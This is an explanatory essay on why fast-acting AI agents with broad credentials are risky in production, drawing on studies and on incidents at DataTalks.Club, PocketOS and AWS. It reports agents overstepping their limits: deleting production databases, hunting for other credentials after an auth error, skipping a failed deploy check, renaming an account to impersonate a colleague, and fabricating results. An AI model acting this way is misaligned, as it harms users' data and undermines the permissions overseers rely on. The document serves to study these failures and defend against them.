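# Why AI agents that act quickly across systems pose distinctive risks in production

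## What agents do in production and why they are allowed to act

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. While a chatbot returns text for a person to use as they see fit, an agent can edit a company's code, run commands on its servers, change records in its databases and send requests to other companies' services. Businesses use agents because they can work without a person attending to each step, but this also makes them dangerous. If an agent mistakes a database that customers are using for a spare one, it can act on that mistake within seconds, while nobody is watching.

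*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that works out for itself how to get what the user wants, rather than following a fixed script as an ordinary program does. The paper divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the judgement. The harness is the software around the model that gives it context, runs its actions and enforces limits. The tools are the services the agent can use, such as email or a command line. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach from there.

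### One task through the loop

Suppose a company tries to release a new version of its online shop and the deployment fails. An engineer asks an agent to find out why and fix it.

The model can only produce text, so it cannot act on a server directly. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the engineer's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the environment. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which asks the harness to carry out one action, such as running a shell command or sending a request to a service. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens after a tool call in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces a message instead of another tool call.

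In the shop's case, the agent's first call fetches the deployment log, which contains the line "no space left on device". Its second call measures folder sizes and shows that a folder named "exports-old" takes up most of the disk. The agent could now delete the folder, move it to cheaper storage, enlarge the disk or ask the engineer, and nobody specified beforehand which it should do. Suppose it deletes the folder, runs the deployment again, sees that it succeeded and reports the problem fixed. This saves the engineer an hour if the folder held leftovers, but the agent would send the same report if the accounts department still drew its monthly invoices from the folder.

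A single turn, from the user's request to the agent's final message, can contain hundreds of tool calls. As Bolin points out, the main output of a coding agent is often the changes it has made on the machine.

How much the deletion matters depends on where it ran. Many companies keep a staging system, a copy for testing, beside production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. A lost folder in staging matters little. The command can run only with a credential, which is a token, key or role that proves to a system that the caller may act. The server checks the credential, not the reasoning behind the command. The deletion fails with an error if the agent's credential covers only the logs and the deployment tool, but a credential that covers every disk the company rents lets one wrong command reach them all. Engineers call everything that a single wrong action could damage its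 blast radius, which depends far more on the credential than on the wording of the task.

### A person, a script and an agent with the same permissions

An engineer with the same credential would take perhaps half an hour to deal with the full disk. The engineer might open the folder before deleting it, see that the newest file dates from this morning, and stop, because a folder of old exports should contain nothing new. A tired engineer can delete the wrong folder too, but each step takes long enough for the engineer to have doubts or for a colleague to ask what is going on.

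A nightly clean-up script that deletes files more than thirty days old from one named folder finishes in a moment. If somebody typed the wrong folder name, it will delete old files from the wrong folder just as quickly. But it won't do anything else, such as search a second folder or enlarge the disk, so a reviewer can read it beforehand, test it in staging and know fairly well what it will do in production.

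An agent works at closer to a script's speed but, like a person, chooses its actions as it goes. That combination weakens the two older protections, review and testing. A reviewer cannot read the commands in advance because the model has not yet produced them. A successful run in staging yesterday is weaker evidence about today, when a different line in the log may lead to a different command. The agent may well notice this morning's file if it lists the dates before deleting, but nothing in the loop requires it to do so.

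Some evidence suggests that people leave most choices of action to coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which concern what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Decisions in the shop were divided the same way, with the engineer deciding that the deployment should work again and the agent deciding to delete a folder.

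Each prompt in these sessions set off around ten actions on average. In about 2% of sessions the average was above 100, and in about one session in 2,300 it was above 500. The share of sessions devoted to operating software (deploying, configuring, running pipelines and monitoring) grew from 14% to 21% over the seven months. This category does not separate production from staging, but it is closer to live systems than writing new code is. Anthropic left out runs started by other programs with no user in the conversation, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, so the sample is missing much of the use in which agents are most autonomous.

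### What autonomy earns

Companies let agents act mainly to save time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, and focuses on 86 systems in production or on trial. Among respondents who gave reasons for building an agent, 80% named higher productivity, 72% fewer hours of human work, and only 12% reducing risk. Interviewed teams reported that even agents that took minutes to respond were ten times faster than people doing the same work. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, so the percentages describe keen early users better than business at large.

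The most specific claims for autonomy itself come from a vendor, Anthropic. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code customers. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that among business customers who adopted the mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for inclusion in the main code). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

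Both figures come from the company that sells the product, and neither article describes assigning users at random. Teams that switch early may already have been producing more, or may have had more work suited to an agent. The ninefold figure is also true almost by definition, because a mode that removes most of the prompts will lengthen the gaps between them. It measures how much less often the agent waits for a person, not how much useful work it does in that time.

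There is independent evidence on the broader question of whether adopting AI coding tools raises output at all. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company whose technology chief had asked for a doubling of output. They compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer began using AI, relative to those of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that pull requests rose to 1.46 times their earlier level at the amount of AI use seen in April 2026. The raw count per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but that includes the effects of other changes at the company. Developers chose when to adopt, so this study was not randomised either, and the size of the effect depends on the method. A simpler estimate puts the average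 gain from adoption at about 42%, but this falls to between 14 and 18% when developers are compared only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, and at that size it is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers think those stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Earlier results summarised by He and colleagues range from speed-ups of 21 to 56% on isolated tasks to a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers. The fairest reading seems to be that the gain is real but its size is uncertain, and Anthropic's 25% is not out of line with that.

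According to the same company's records, some of the extra work fell to reviewers, and the load on each one doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers had to undo merged changes no more often than before, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, the company had set out only to produce more, and roughly one change in three now passed without a person reading it.

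### How much agents already do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the fullest public account of what agents do in production. It analyzes both a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, with each call viewed in isolation, and Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed alongside better models.

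More experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often too, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible for code, which a person can inspect and correct before release. Such supervision helps less with a command like the deletion in the shop, which finishes before anyone has read it.

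Of the sampled tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

These shares are uncertain. Claude classified each call from the surrounding context, and staff who checked its work found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Safeguards may be undercounted, since a customer may have a review step that Anthropic cannot observe. The sample covers one provider and mixes live use with tests. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

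The 0.8% amounts to one call in 125, and some agents make hundreds of calls in a turn, although irreversible actions surely cluster in certain jobs. Reversible actions can also cause harm. If an agent shuts down a service, the company can restart it, but customers go without it in the meantime.

Builders of custom agents have often been stricter. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. One team gave its agent read-only access to investigate faults in live systems, so it wrote bug reports and engineers made any changes. Other teams let an agent make changes in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and ran rule-based checks before anything reached production. The survey responses date from 2025, and general-purpose coding agents have since moved towards fewer stops. By the summer of 2026, according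 to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. In February, new users had to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's current documentation, now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so new users have to opt in to approving each action.

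### What a pause costs

A pause before a risky action gives someone a chance to catch a mistake, but it also removes some of the reason for using an agent. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that always proceeds without asking will sometimes misread what the user wanted.

Approving a command takes only a few seconds, but an agent may wait much longer for someone to be there to approve it. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at ten in the evening and it ran until five, leaving three pull requests for the morning. If it had stopped at five past ten with a question, it would have waited all night for an answer. He usually keeps three or four sessions going at once, and if each stopped at every command, he would do little except answer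 them. The benefit of a pause also depends on how closely the person approving the command looks at it, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) observes that people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve.

Some users decide case by case whether to let an agent act without review. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most of his work but turns it off when a session touches production infrastructure, and then verifies each tool call himself. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against what the agent could plausibly get wrong and how catastrophic that would be. In the article announcing the new default, Anthropic similarly advises customers to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

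## How an agent comes to take a wrong action

When nobody is attacking the system, an agent commonly goes wrong in one of two ways. It may understand the task but do more than the user allowed, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. Or it may try to do only what the user asked but be wrong about what its command will affect, which Anthropic calls an honest mistake about blast radius. Anthropic also lists two other causes, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads and a misaligned model pursuing its own goals, though it says it does not currently see the latter in practice.

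### Missing permission and missing facts

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents misbehaving. In one case adapted from that log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it can exist on an engineer's own machine, on the team's shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another case, a user of a computing cluster said "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to somebody else.

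Both users left out a detail, and the agent guessed it. In the branch case, the agent knew what it was deleting but lacked permission to delete it. In the job case, it had permission to cancel a job but did not know whose job this was. The distinction is not sharp, and Anthropic classifies some misread instructions as overeagerness. Other cases in the log are clearer because no missing fact explains them. One agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Another reran a deployment that had failed a preliminary check, using an option to skip the check.

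*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents infer permission. It counts an action as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, even implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a place the researchers had marked as sensitive. In one scenario, the agent is casually asked to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file holding the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, and three of the four products tested destroyed the credentials.

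The researchers then ran pairs of prompts that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs with the paragraph and in 17.1% of those without it. Every model they compared overstepped more often without the paragraph, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. Agents seem much better at keeping to a written boundary than at inferring one, and people rarely write down everything they don't want done. The product around the model also made a large difference. Three products that let the agent continue by default had overstepping rates between 5.4 and 27.7%, depending on the model, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, stayed between 0.2 and 4.5%.

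*SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across twenty agent-model pairings. Neither set of figures measures how often this happens in ordinary work, because both projects designed their tasks to make it easy for an agent to overreach.

Newer models do better on this. Anthropic reported that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially between its models Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In its June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model still sometimes takes such actions to serve a user's goals. It added that analysis of the model's internal workings indicates the model is aware of transgressing as it does so. If that is right, some overeager actions are not misunderstandings about permission, and a clearer instruction may not be enough to prevent them.

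### The DataTalks.Club deletion

An incident in early 2026 started from a mistake about facts. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community offering free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February, Claude Code deleted the live system behind its course platform. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

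Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file and uses that file to determine what exists. The command "terraform apply" creates anything in the description that is missing from the state file, while "terraform destroy" deletes everything the state file lists.

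That evening he was setting up a website for a second project. To save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, he told the agent to add the site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Grigorev was working on a new laptop, and the state file, Terraform's list of existing resources, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He had switched off the permission prompts, so the agent began creating them before he realized this. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent replied that Terraform was operating as if nothing existed yet.

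By then some duplicate resources existed alongside the real system. Grigorev told the agent to identify the new resources, delete only those and leave production alone. The agent started removing them one at a time with the command-line tool for AWS, the Amazon cloud service that hosted the platform. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder, including the original state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, and Grigorev did not notice that this replaced the new state file with the original.

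The agent then ran into something it could not delete individually. It proposed "terraform destroy" instead, arguing that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent run the command. The command deleted the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers, along with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too, and AWS could restore the data a day later only because it still had a copy.

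The agent assumed that the state file listed only the duplicates. That was true earlier in the evening, when the same command would have removed only them. Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a laptop setup error that left the automation unable to tell the live system from the duplicates. That error, which left the state file missing, explains the duplicates but not the deletion. The database became a target when the correct file was restored and the agent continued as if the list had not changed.

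Terraform normally lists everything it is about to delete and waits for someone to type "yes". Seeing the course database on that list would have corrected the mistaken belief. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips the wait. The agent could also have read the state file first, or compared it with the inventory of duplicates it had just made. An hour earlier, Grigorev had stopped the agent after seeing an implausible number of resources, but this time nobody checked the number.

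Grigorev does not blame the agent. He saw the command and let it run, and he had mentioned the archive before checking that the clean-up was finished. But he told Rootly that he would never have done this by hand, because he knows what happens when you run "destroy" with a production state file in the working folder. The agent had unpacked the archive and Grigorev knew what was in it, but neither connected these facts.

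### Rebuilding incidents to find the cause

Even a candid account from one man cannot establish whether another agent would have made the same mistake, or which circumstance caused it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They took public reports of incidents and rebuilt each incident offline in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blames and one that is identical except that the hazard is removed. Most of the incidents that caused real damage involved no attacker. If agents do damage in the first version but not in the second, the report was probably right about the cause.

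In one rebuild of a reported incident, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a repository whose automated tests recreate a table in the production database. If the agent runs the tests to check its fix, it wipes 1,206 live records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database, so running them is harmless. Across 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, five current models did the reported damage in 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard present and in at most 1% without it.

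The researchers then took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, cut each off just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again several times. They changed one thing at a time, such as removing the task's request for the step or adding a warning about the hazard. A change counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions. The two most common were that the task had asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53), and some sessions had both. In another 42 sessions, none of the changes helped, including a warning right before the step. Two of the five models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accounted for 37 of those.

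They also had a model read 164 harmful sessions from two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had already received output that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard in its own text before acting.

The wording of a warning greatly affected how often the models caused harm. On the incidents that the models repeated most reliably, one version added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would wipe the production database. This cut harm to 1 in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. With a neutral note, the rate stayed between 83 and 98%. Repeating the user's rule in the request kept it between 67 and 80%.

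This seems to conflict with Qu and colleagues' finding that a written boundary worked very well, but I think the agent was missing something different in each case. In the tidy-up, the agent could see which file it was deleting and needed to know whether it was allowed to. In the bug fix, a rule against changing production is of little use if the agent has not connected running the tests with production. Grigorev had given the agent such a rule, and it deleted production while, as far as anyone can tell, still treating it as a set of duplicates.

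Wang, Alam and colleagues classify the DataTalks.Club deletion as an incident where an agent acted on the wrong target. They also recreated a "terraform destroy" with an old state file, and two current models did no damage in twelve sessions. Newer models may check more carefully. It is equally possible that the recreation lacked whatever caused the original agent's mistake, since published reports of Terraform deletions include little about the session before the command.

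### False premises and unused evidence

Acting on an unchecked assumption is also the most common way for coding agents to fail at ordinary tasks. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on a benchmark of command-line tasks, looking for the error that determined each failure. A model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run. False assumptions about the task or the environment caused 30.7% of these errors, more than any other cause. Errors in which the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information made up 57.9% in total, and lack of knowledge or skill made up 32.8%.

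In one run an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong place, and the first error message came 21 steps after the mistake. Delays were normal, though usually shorter. In the median failed run the decisive error came at step 7, and when a visible sign of trouble appeared at all, it typically came around step 16. The models in this study date from 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of today's agents. The kinds of mistake probably carry over better, because they closely match the newer models' behaviour in the rebuilt incidents.

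In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task. They asked whether anything was in place to correct mistakes during the run, and traced each failure to the earliest fault whose consequences reached it. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. About 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search that was never run. Another 11% were misread or dropped observations.

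In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway, like the checker that noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the false belief or faulty plan that later steps relied on. Typically the system made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem recurred in another form.

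The researchers also judged which safeguards could have addressed each fault. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have done so in 74% of runs, fixing the task's scope in advance in 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting in 43%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, which a restored agent would have followed again. The researchers made these judgements by reading the runs and did not rerun them with the safeguards in place.

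The finding that no response worked comes from a sample of failed runs, which excludes any run in which an agent noticed its error, removed it and finished the task. Zhao and colleagues also studied successful runs, and found that 71% of them had recovered from at least one error. Agents responded to some sign of error in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs, counting only responses made before failure became inevitable. The figures from Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore describe how agents behave in runs that fail, not the share of all errors that agents leave uncorrected.

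The study has other limits. A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and the researchers have no measure of how far human annotators would agree. For 88 of the runs, they compared its results with existing human labels of the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's results were within one step of the human labels in 59% of cases. The tasks were benchmark questions and programming exercises in sandboxes. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study can show how an agent's false belief persists, but not how it would affect a live database.

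Wang, Wen and colleagues describe one run, outside their sample, in which the belief affected others. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it changed its own account name to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for an answer. The account kept the new name.

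### How small error rates add up

Even an agent that seldom makes mistakes will make some if it takes enough steps. Suppose each step has the same probability p of being wrong, whatever happened before it. A single step is then right with probability 1 − p, and n steps in a row are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each step has about a 39.4% chance of making at least one error in 500 steps (1 − 0.999^500).

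| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Few requests lead to 500 actions, but fifty tasks of ten steps each together carry the same 39.4% chance of at least one error. However, the formula counts errors of every kind, and most errors in most jobs do no lasting damage.

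The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. In software engineering tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

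One error might follow another because later steps build on the earlier one, as every page of the website did once the agent was in the wrong folder. A hard task also produces more errors throughout, so errors would cluster even if none of them caused the next.

A third possibility is that models imitate their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning, in which the model looks up numbers in a given list and keeps a running total. The researchers changed the share of errors in the history of the model's earlier answers. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, beyond the accuracy they lost from length alone. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Many of today's agents reason this way, so imitation probably matters less for them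 than the other two causes.

When errors cluster, more runs have no errors than if errors were independent, but a run that does go wrong tends to contain several in a row. The software engineering figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run, assuming for simplicity that each step depends only on the one before. If those errors were independent, a run of 28 steps, the average length of these runs, would contain at least one error about 75% of the time. With clustering, it does so about 57% of the time.

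Agents also correct some of their errors, which the formula doesn't account for. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate depended heavily on the feedback they got from their environment. Software engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests or error messages exposed the mistakes. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had less feedback to confirm a fix and solved only 19% of tasks.

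Wang, Wen and colleagues use a simple probability model to show how much correcting errors helps. An agent starts with no errors and has a 3% chance of making one at each step. Once it has made an error, there is a 5% chance at each further step that the error turns into an irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects itself, it has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step, its chance of getting through rises to about 60%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why catching errors quickly can matter as much as making fewer of them.

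An agent can correct a mistake only while there is still time, and a deletion may leave none. The website agent could have moved its pages once the error message appeared, whereas "terraform destroy" caused the damage as soon as it ran and then reported success. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, of which 75% were irreversible and none was necessary for the task. In 97% of cases the agent acted without acknowledging any risk. One of these runs closely resembles the online shop's full disk. After getting the message "No space left on device", the agent cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

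## How credentials and permissions let one error reach critical systems

An agent's wrong decision does damage only if some system carries it out. A server accepts or rejects a request based on the credential, not the reason for the request. Checking the credential doesn't reveal whether a person or a model wrote the request, or whether the sender has confused one database with another.

This arrangement is much older than AI agents, and it works tolerably well for people because they leave most of their permissions unused. A company may let an engineer delete any of its databases so that she can deal with a rare emergency, and she may go years without deleting one. An agent that runs on her laptop under her credentials has the same power as soon as it starts. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns on its security blog that developers' credentials often carry broad permissions on the assumption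 that the developer will use judgement, and that an agent inherits those permissions but not the developer's judgement. AWS therefore advises companies to assume that an agent may use any permission it holds.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. PocketOS's founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data, replied a few days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two companies largely agree on what the agent did but disagree about who was to blame.

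The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Crane does not explain how deleting it was supposed to help. One possible explanation is that some databases store their password on the volume, so a database with an empty volume would accept a new password.

The agent needed a Railway credential to delete anything on Railway. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of his services, with Railway's command-line tool. The agent attached the token to a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give the service commands. The request specified the operation "volumeDelete" and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume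 immediately, with no confirmation step. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the agent's action was overeager. It probably also involved a false belief about the target. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the events but is weak evidence of what caused them, because a model produces such statements from patterns in its training data and the conversation, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

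The evidence about the token is better. The agent was working in staging, but the token it found gave access to everything in Crane's Railway account, including production. Crane writes that he did not know this and would never have stored the token if he had. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers. He also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious, and that the easiest way to get one gave it more access than the work required.

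People could make the same mistake. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had found two volumes attached to one database and used the same API operation to delete the wrong one, which held production data (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately, whereas deletions made through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, could be undone for 48 hours. At least one person at Railway therefore knew about this difference before the PocketOS incident.

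### When the data came back

Published accounts of the PocketOS incident disagree about dates and about how much data the company lost, mostly because they describe different moments.

Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database also dates it to 24 April. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (ABC News) that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, "the day after the initial incident", but that Sunday was two days after the deletion and one day after his post. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the announcement, dated Monday 27 April. A message sent late on Sunday in the United States could show either date, depending on the reader's time zone.

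On the Saturday, Crane believed the volume's backups had disappeared with it, and the most recent copy he could use was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the rental firms that used PocketOS reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Tom's Hardware reports that the data was later recovered, apparently in full.

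Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. That figure leaves out the time before they connected, which was most of the outage. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. It also isn't clear that every customer could have counted on the disaster copies. In the earlier case, the Railway employee called the deletion permanent and did not mention them. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) later announced that the company had extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

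### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Railway and Crane at least agreed that an agent had made the call, but Amazon barely mentions the agent involved in its account of a December 2025 outage.

The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one region in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes to the system. According to a summary of that report, The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes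 would normally require.

Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (in AWS, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the same issue could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It called the event extremely limited and said no customers had inquired about it.

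Both sides agree that a second incident happened, but they disagree about where. Amazon employees linked it to another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. The newspaper's sources say an agent chose to delete a live environment, and Amazon says the role allowed the deletion. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observed that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

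If both accounts are true, a correctly configured role would have blocked Kiro's deletion, so Amazon is right to name the role as a cause. But an engineer doing the repair by hand with the same faulty role would have caused an outage only by also choosing to delete the environment. Amazon is right that any tool could have done this, but that doesn't mean every tool or engineer was equally likely to. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, which is a separate question about frequency.

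Amazon also said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. That is hard to reconcile with AWS's own security advice, which describes agents with developers' permissions as a particular danger. Neither account is easy to check. The Financial Times relied on anonymous employees, while Amazon has the internal review of the outage and sells Kiro to customers.

### Which token would have stopped the call

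The standard remedy in both cases is least privilege, which means giving an actor only the permissions its current task needs. Railway offers four kinds of credential, so we can work out what would have happened to the PocketOS agent's request under each.

| Credential | What it reaches | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach | No, the agent used one of these |
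| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | No, unless production was in another workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Probably, if made for staging; probably not, if made for production |
| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects the user selects, at a chosen level of access | Yes with read-only access; no with full administrator access to production |

A workspace is a group of projects that a team shares. Railway's *Access groups* tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. If PocketOS kept staging and production in the same workspace, replacing the account token with a workspace token would have made no difference.

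A project token is much narrower, because it works only for one environment, such as staging, within one project, according to Railway's *Public API*. Railway should therefore have refused a request that used a staging token to delete a production volume. However, neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how a volume that the agent took for a staging one came to hold the production database. If both environments used the same volume, a staging token might have been enough to delete it.

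But Crane had made his token to manage domains, presumably those of his live service, not for staging work. The narrowest suitable choice for that job would have been a project token for production, which can probably delete volumes too. A customer who uses the API reported in September 2026 that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes (0xsikipon, in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*). Even a carefully chosen token could therefore have let the agent delete Crane's production database.

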